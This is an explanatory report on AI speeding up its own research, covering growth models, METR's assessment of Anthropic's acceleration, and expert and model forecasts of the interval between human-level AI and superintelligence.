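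With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 again, the human-only share must fall by at least 44% each time the technology doubles if no amount of one research task can replace another. If the tasks can partly replace one another, with an elasticity of 0.5, a fall of about 25% is enough. Ten doublings with a 25% fall each time would reduce a share of 10% to roughly 0.6%. The share would have to keep falling at this pace even when only the tasks hardest for AI remained, such as judging which research direction is worth a year's effort. Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

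AI may also improve only part of the system it works on. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million. If AI makes one of them a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls only by about half, from $100 million to just over $50 million. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, because progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI can improve the other process as well. A spurt can also end when a method gets close to its natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast on that chip.

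Some researchers expect AI to do best at problems where it can easily check its own answers. It might therefore improve very quickly at making programs efficient without gaining much of the judgement it needs to manage a company or run a long investigation. Such progress could still lead to broader ability if the AI discovered, for example, a much better way for models to learn from experience. Until then, AI research could accelerate while AI remained below human level at other work.

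### Ideas that get harder to find

In fields from farming to computer chips, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more researchers. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued in 2026 that AI shows the same pattern. Progress has accelerated, but research spending has risen even faster, so each gain costs more than the last. They fitted an economic model to the data and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

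Their evidence bears on how large β is, but showing that ideas get harder to find isn't enough to rule out an explosion. In the *r* = 1.2 example, every doubling of efficiency makes further improvement 29% slower, but progress still accelerates because the workforce doubles as well. Ideas would get harder to find whether progress was going to explode or fade, so Garicano and Imas's case depends on how much faster effort has had to grow than efficiency.

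Other fields also couldn't expand their research workforces as quickly as AI could. The number of researchers in the United States took about seventy years to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think that if AI did all the work, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the research workforce that much within months or years. This comparison supports a fast takeoff, but it relies on a formula that economists have tested mainly against growth of a few percent a year. Some problems also have to be solved in order, which limits how much extra researchers can speed them up.

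### The time each generation takes

A new AI can't help build its successor until its own training is finished. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and faster thinking doesn't automatically shorten them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that most mathematical models leave out this delay, which he calls the generation time, because in their equations every tiny improvement immediately contributes to further improvement.

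This matters most for claims about infinite growth. In the *r* = 1.2 example, each doubling takes about 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into the first 30 months. Mathematicians call the point where growth becomes infinite a singularity. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a version in 1985. If AI does the work of improving computers, and each doubling of computing speed lets it work twice as fast, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total.

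Ord shows that this kind of growth requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If every generation takes at least a day, only finitely many can occur before any given date, so AI's ability stays finite no matter how much each one adds. If generation times do shrink quickly enough, even a fixed improvement per generation would produce a singularity. Few people expect infinite ability, but Ord's result shows that the usual equations make runaway growth look easier than it is.

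A minimum generation time has much less effect on the length of the interval. If each generation doubles efficiency and takes at least a month, the first ten doublings in the *r* = 1.2 example still take 15 months, and twenty take 25 months instead of 22. With a three-month minimum, ten doublings would take at least 30 months. But if each three-month generation made the software eight times as efficient, four generations would be enough, and they would take a year.

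Developers may also shorten the wait by training a finished model further or giving it better tools, instead of starting again. More efficient methods can reach the same ability in a shorter training run. Ord expects each kind of improvement to still take some minimum time. Redesigning the software around a model may take seconds, while designing new chip-making equipment can take decades, but he thinks the gains from redesigning the software alone would soon run out.

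He considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Growth would start at the pace of human research and accelerate as AI shortened each generation. Once generations could get no shorter, growth would settle into a much faster but steady exponential, then level off as AI approached an upper limit. The available data or the type of chip might set that limit far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

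### How strong the feedback is in 2026

The simple model assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop can already sustain an acceleration while people still do part of the work, without growth in staff or compute. They multiply together the returns to research, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much AI's capability rises when the software becomes more efficient. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

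The calculation sets the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. It uses the 6.5 points on the Epoch index as the effect of efficiency on capability. With these values, the loop becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%.

Researchers have hardly any direct evidence on that last quantity, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a recent Claude model makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. This estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because research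 needs more than labour. On these figures, the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

However, the threshold is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If everything else stayed the same, the returns to research would then be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the 9% figure. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18%. Research effort is also harder to measure now that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for AI coding has grown a hundredfold in six months.

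Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to cause an explosion. Each point on Cunningham and colleagues' index would then add only 1.5–3% to research effort. Over 16 points, AI would have raised research effort by roughly 30–60%, compared with the fourfold gain in productivity that Anthropic's engineers report. Much of the disagreement about the present is therefore about how far the engineers' own estimates reflect real progress in research.

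Neither calculation shows how long the loop will stay below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think each point of capability is becoming more useful for research. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for instance, helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note on the paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it call their figures a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

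Ord doubts that better measurements of this kind could settle the question. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, ability stays finite at every date, even though the early growth looks like the start of a singularity. The opposite mistake is also possible, since weak returns today could become much stronger once AI learns to do a task that had been holding research back. Whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the whole future relationship between ability and the rate of improvement, and any measurement covers only a small part of it.

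Whether AI progress looks steady or accelerating can also depend on the choice of measure. The chess programs' steady gain of about 43 Elo points a year looks like a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same record can also be read as strength growing by about 28% a year. METR's time horizon has a different problem. It would become infinite if a model never failed at the kinds of tasks in METR's test set, however long they were, even though that model might still be unable to learn a new job.

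Ord still counts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. He suggests also tracking how the returns change and how quickly each generation of AI contributes to the next. He proposes that governments consider requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

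## What has been measured of AI speeding up AI research

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge how much AI speeds up its own development from public benchmarks and engineers' impressions of their own work. Anthropic then let METR examine its internal records. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but that the true figure could easily be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

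### How METR compared the rates

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures for several kinds of training, staff numbers, records of past efficiency gains and data on how much the company spends running AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared.

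The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanatory page, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have been tested on both the internal and public benchmarks, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first.

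METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Such a ratio depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. Suppose the index used to rise by 14 points a year and now rises by 26.6, a ratio of 1.9. If Anthropic's early scores understated its progress and the old rate was really 19 points, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores showed, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

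The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hasn't released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three of these models between July and October. The newest scores strengthen the case for acceleration, but outsiders can't test the models that produced them.

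Released models show no comparable doubling. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks ahead of the trend on the Epoch index. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend line through the company's earlier leading models, or roughly five months of progress. But Claude Opus 4.7, which came out afterwards, was back near the line. Someone looking only at public models could therefore see one unusually good model and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz argues that the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

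The two indexes also seem to measure different abilities. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and more tasks that require a model to act over many steps, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. If he is right, Anthropic's index is a better guide than Epoch's to AI's usefulness in AI research, but not to its progress in general, for which Epoch's is better. Anthropic may also have sped up much more than its rivals.

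### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR, which had Anthropic's training figures, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration in scores. Larger training runs usually produce better models, but Anthropic's compute was already growing before October 2025. Steady growth would have kept the scores rising at a steady rate, so compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

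Cunningham and colleagues found that a 2.7-fold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch index. If Anthropic's index behaves similarly, raising its annual gain from 14 points to 26.6 through compute alone would require yearly compute growth to jump from, say, fourfold to roughly 27-fold. METR could hardly have overlooked a jump that large in the company's records.

With compute ruled out, causes other than AI could still explain the acceleration. Anthropic may have hired better researchers, collected better data or found a better way to train. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes an earlier acceleration to models that reason at length before answering. A new method like that can speed up progress even if people do all the research. METR thinks other causes probably explain a large part of the acceleration in late 2025, but that most of the present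 acceleration comes from AI. Its guess, which it calls very uncertain, is about 80%.

The 80% applies only to the extra speed. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.8 of the old rate, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times that rate. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. With the same 80% share, AI's speedup would be about 1.2 times if progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and about 2.1 times if progress is 3 times as fast.

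So far, AI contributes mainly by assisting people. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although they had seen early signs that it might soon.

METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This counts against the objection that a shortage of experiments would hold back an intelligence explosion. However, METR changed its view several times as it received more detailed information, and isn't confident in its present one. A laboratory working at twice its old pace may also be far from limits that a million AI researchers would reach quickly.

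### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on missing material. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

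Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help other developers go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. Until it does, outsiders can see METR's conclusions but only some of the reasons for them.

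METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and improving capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR notes that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. None of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong. Independent researchers would normally resolve such doubts by repeating the analysis, but they can't do that here.

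The index has limits that full publication wouldn't remove. It measures tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so progress on messier work may not have doubled. Chan and Huamani list this among METR's main caveats in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. METR says its estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the index has sometimes underestimated how much a new model could do in practice.

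### Anthropic's threshold

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

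By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

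The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its plan for managing the risks of more capable models, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that a model family crosses this threshold if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

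METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks the company has already crossed it. An estimate of about two, with 1.3 and 3 both credible, is too uncertain to establish whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it makes the company's public assurance in August look too confident.

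### Research led by AI

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the percentages may be too high if those models tend to exaggerate Claude's role. A constant bias wouldn't explain such a steep rise, though a change in how the models rate work could.

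If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also assists with much of the rest, or smaller, if supervision takes a lot of time or Claude's share includes work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing.

OpenAI set itself the target of building an "automated research intern", and said in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that by its own measurements it had done so. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the company's priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.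 A system that needs help that often may still save a researcher days of work, but OpenAI's definition is based on what the system can do and doesn't require it to save time.

Naam, who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, thinks OpenAI's results on real research tasks are much weaker than its benchmark scores. He thinks time horizons on those tasks are short and have hardly improved.

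Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested larger pieces of research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

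Two projects are a very small sample, and both models are older than the ones behind METR's latest figures. The authors may also have preferred their own approach to the questions. Still, the results fit what Anthropic's researchers told METR. AI can take over much of the engineering before it can be trusted to decide what to investigate or whether a result is good.

### Eight times the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day as in earlier years. Anthropic says this is almost certainly more than the real gain in productivity. For several reasons, a gain in engineers' productivity can lead to a smaller gain in the pace of AI progress.

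When code took a long time to write, engineers chose the most valuable programs first. Now that code is quick to write, they also write programs they used to skip, so the average line of code is less valuable. Engineering is only one part of research, which also needs ideas, experiments and chips. Duplicated work also makes progress grow more slowly than research effort.

The table shows how an eightfold increase carries through these steps, assuming that each quantity grows as a power of the one above it. The three exponents are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 in the cautious case and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 in the generous case.

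| | Cautious case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 8 times | 8 times |
| Useful engineering | 2.8 times | 5.3 times |
| Research effort | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| Pace of progress | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |

These exponents are only illustrations, but they show that eight times as much code is compatible with either METR's estimate of a doubling or a much smaller speed-up.

Staff estimates of their own productivity gains are even higher. In informal polls in October, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and an individual's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's. If a team prepares experiments 12 times as fast but its chips can run only twice as many, it gets at most twice as many results.

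Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold gain would mean if taken literally. Anthropic would do equally well if it had no AI assistance but every technical employee did all their work, including thinking, writing and meetings, four times as fast. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

People can be wrong about whether AI is helping them. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

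The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how useful current models are. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes newer data suggesting that AI now speeds developers up. However, the experiment no longer gives a reliable estimate, because many developers had become reluctant to work without AI and held back some of the tasks where they expected it to help most. The lesson about self-reports still applies to Anthropic's polls, since the developers in 2025 continued to believe that AI had sped them up even after finishing the work.

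### From the approach to the interval

Most of these measurements concern the approach to human-level AI. A faster rise in Anthropic's index brings its arrival closer, and so does a system that can do several days of research under direction. The share of research that Claude leads indicates how near the company is to handing the work over to AI. That share can't rise any further once AI leads all of the research, which is when the length of the interval becomes the main question.

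Tests of research judgement help in estimating both when human-level AI will arrive and how much it could speed up research afterwards. If AI is slow to learn to choose good questions and recognise bad results, human-level AI will take longer to arrive. But by then AI would have learned to do both, so one of the main limits on how much it can speed up research would already be gone.

Repeating METR's assessment as AI takes on more of the work would give the best evidence about the interval. Suppose Claude's share rises from 26% to 80% and Anthropic's progress goes from twice the old rate to six times, while its chip supply grows no faster than before. A shortage of compute for experiments would look like a weak obstacle, and a short interval would become more likely. If progress stayed at about twice the old rate despite the larger share, something other than the number of AI researchers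 would be holding it back, and the same limit might continue to slow research after AI reached human level.

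## How long forecasters expect the interval to be

Forecasters estimate the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence by asking experts or building models. These methods more often produce an arrival date for human-level AI, which doesn't show how long the interval will be. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2035 may expect superintelligence in 2036 or in 2080. A date for superintelligence is more informative because it sets an upper limit on the interval. If human-level AI doesn't exist yet and superintelligence arrives within a year, the interval must be shorter than a year.

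### What AI researchers have expected since 2012

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked about the interval directly in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They counted a machine as human-level if it could do the work of most professions no worse than an ordinary person. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, and then estimate how likely machine intelligence was to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years of its arrival. The median answers were 10% for 2 years and 75% for 30 years.

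Of the 549 people invited to take the survey, 170 replied, including 72 who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the respondents were leading experts, defined as being among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. Those 29 gave a 50% chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level machine intelligence, while the conference group gave a 90% chance.

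AI Impacts put a similar question to much larger samples of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the first survey in 2016, and Slate Star Codex Abridged (2017) gives the number of replies. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, adds the third, from 2023. The later two surveys defined human level as the point when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then judged how soon after that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions", which could mean vastly more capable or just vastly cheaper.

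| Survey | Replies | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, all groups | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |
| – conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| – conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| – Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 5% | 55% |
| – 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
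| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 60% |

These answers give a rough estimate of the interval's length if we assume that, between the second and thirtieth years after human-level AI, superintelligence has the same chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't already arrived. The 2023 medians then imply a 50% chance of superintelligence within about 22 years of human-level AI, and Müller and Bostrom's overall medians imply a 50% chance within about 15 years.

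Those numbers may depend heavily on how the question was worded. When Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of human-level AI by certain fixed years, the answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. When they asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, the answer was 17 years away. The interval question used only fixed years, so the other wording might have produced a shorter interval. The definition of human-level AI seems to have mattered less than it should have. AI Impacts' definition is much more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, which ought to leave less time before superintelligence, but its respondents didn't expect a shorter interval.

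Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for human-level AI came forward by 13 years, but the answers about the interval stayed the same. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey received 1,580 usable replies to 19,874 invitations, and respondents put human-level AI at 2042, another five years earlier. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from. Sarma and colleagues warn of the opposite bias, that surveys of AI researchers may attract people who are optimistic about the field.

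AI Impacts also asked about the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI that does nearly all research makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2022, 33% of respondents thought the argument was likely to be right, 46% thought it unlikely and 21% gave it about even odds. Interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggest that researchers still disagree about whether such an explosion is possible.

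All these surveys are better evidence of what researchers believed than of how long the interval will be. In 2012 and 2013, when Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science and 40% chose neural networks, which now underlie every leading system. People who couldn't foresee the method had little basis for estimating how quickly it would improve after reaching human level.

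### Estimates built from models

Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds gives a median of about three years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. It gives roughly a one-in-four chance that the transition takes less than a year and a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. The length of the transition depends mostly on how much more effective compute the last tasks need than the first 20%. If they needed a thousand times as much, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the transition would take three years. If AI sped up that growth to a hundredfold a year, it would take 18 months.

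Those three years cover the approach to human level, so people who quote them as the length of the interval have the wrong period.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, starts his estimate closer to human level, at the full automation of AI research. His median estimate is that algorithms would improve by five to six orders of magnitude, or 17 to 20 doublings, in the following year. Cunningham and colleagues put each doubling at roughly 4.5 points on the Epoch index, so this would add about 75 to 90 points, around twice the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra. If that gain is enough for superintelligence, the interval would be a year or less.

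*AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in 2025, also describes a takeoff of about a year. AI takes over all coding, then all AI research, and then surpasses people at everything, all during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion. His median estimate had moved to 2028 before publication.

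In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They wrote that at that rate the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or about a year and a half. They later raised the pace estimate to about 75%. But applying the same factor to the takeoff assumes that it would slow down as much as the progress leading up to it. How fast benchmark scores rose in 2025, when people did nearly all the research, is weak evidence of how fast AI would improve once it did the research itself.

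### The AI Futures Project's November update

Five days after METR published its report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier by years. The title of its post mentions the intelligence explosion, but most of the forecasts are about when particular kinds of AI will arrive.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Earlier forecast | November 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo gave 50% before 2029; Eli Lifland's median was about 2030 | Likely in 2027 |
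| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work | Lifland's median in January 2026 was 2035 | 35–65% before 2028 |

The 2027 forecast for the AI researcher in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. This first milestone could come before human-level AI, because an AI that surpasses everyone at AI research may still be worse than people at other work. The second milestone is beyond human-level AI but may fall short of superintelligence.

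Together, the two forecasts still imply at least a 35–65% chance that the all-round expert follows the AI researcher by about a year or less. Neither existed when the post appeared, so if the all-round expert arrives before 2028, the gap must be less than 14 months. The forecasters also discuss a simple model of Davidson's in which superintelligence is about a year away if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion, which would leave only months for the interval.

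The project used several methods to estimate when the AI researcher might arrive. Extending the recent trend in research taste (judgement about which ideas to pursue) gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff estimates of their own productivity gains gives mid-2028. These calculations leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work.

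Several of the methods rely on the same few figures from Anthropic, so the agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks. The project's more elaborate model has a more serious problem, because its date comes from simulated histories that it had treated as very unlikely. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report that AI is already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance. They kept the model, discarded the histories that didn't match METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027 from the rest. If METR's figure is too high, or the model is wrong about how AI speeds up research, those may be the wrong histories to keep. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no firm conclusion.

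From the same evidence, Mowshowitz puts the chance of the AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks the whole approach relies on misleading charts. He compares forecasts of time horizons with data on work inside OpenAI. He finds that the length of real research tasks AI could handle with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. His objection is strongest against forecasts that extend benchmark scores. It is weaker against METR's report, which drew on the company's internal records, although METR's main measure also consists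 of tests that a machine can grade.

### Christiano's shorter timetable

Although Christiano is a gradualist, he warned in his Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that there is a serious chance of AI far beyond human ability within 6 to 12 months. He expects AI to start automating AI research, as it has already automated much of mathematics, and so to improve much faster within the next year or two. This could soon produce billions of AI agents that outperform the best people at almost everything and think much faster. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

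He was describing a danger and did not claim it was the most likely outcome. Much of the risk he sees lies more than a year away. If the fastest version came true, though, the remaining progress to human level and the whole interval would have to fit into about a year.

This is hard to reconcile with his 2018 description, in which weaker AI transforms the economy well before superintelligence exists. For world output to double in the four years to the end of 2027, it would have to grow by more than 80% in 2027 alone, after three years at about 3%. General AI systems would also have no time to start earning the tens of trillions of dollars a year that he expected them to earn before superintelligence. Yudkowsky's view that the economy would grow at an ordinary rate until superintelligence arrived would be more accurate.

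The takeoff might still count as slow under Christiano's formal test, which compares the timing of two doublings of output and doesn't involve superintelligence. Even a superintelligence would need time to build factories and power stations, so output might double between 2028 and 2032 before it first doubled in a single year.

His argument about the path has held up better. Up to GPT-6 Astra, slightly worse versions have come first, as he expected. He now fears an acceleration caused by AI taking over more and more of the research, not by a missing component that turns a weak system into a strong one overnight. He also did not claim in his 2018 essay that AI would stay at human level for long. But the assumption that useful but weaker versions would be around for years no longer holds. His lectures describe a takeoff that is both continuous and fast.

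His alarm is not typical even among people who worry about AI taking over. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most of them still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months. It also describes the group as a small circle. Christiano, Cotra and Kokotajlo all issued warnings within weeks of one another, and the most influential new evidence was METR's heavily redacted report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgements would be.

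### More cautious and slower views

In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues treat an intelligence explosion as possible but uncertain. Besides Hinton and Bengio, the 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and academics in philosophy and economics. Their calculation of a tenfold speed-up applies only if AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back.

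People with very different interests signed that text, so its caution is more informative than one person's forecast. It isn't independent of the faster estimates, though, because Davidson and Eth helped write it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts expects much slower progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert forecasts artificial general intelligence by 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The forecast uses a demanding definition, under which the AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert expects AI to have become something like a "technology of the century" by 2040, which would be a very large change but much smaller than machines surpassing people at everything.

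The panel's figures are easy to misquote. The institute's report first presented one result as a 23% probability of a "rapid" scenario by 2030. According to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the corrected result is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fits best. An expert could be nearly certain that progress will be slow and still give that answer if they expected about a quarter of their colleagues to judge it differently.

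Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that the current approach will reach human-level intelligence. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him calling large language models "not a viable path" to it.

Neither the panel's date nor LeCun's doubt about language models implies a long interval. Byrnes shares that doubt but expects a takeoff of at most two years once somebody finds the right design. A later arrival could even shorten the interval, because there would be more chips to run the first human-level system.

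### Track records and assumptions

Forecasts of the interval can't be checked yet because it hasn't happened, but past forecasts of the pace of AI progress can be. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

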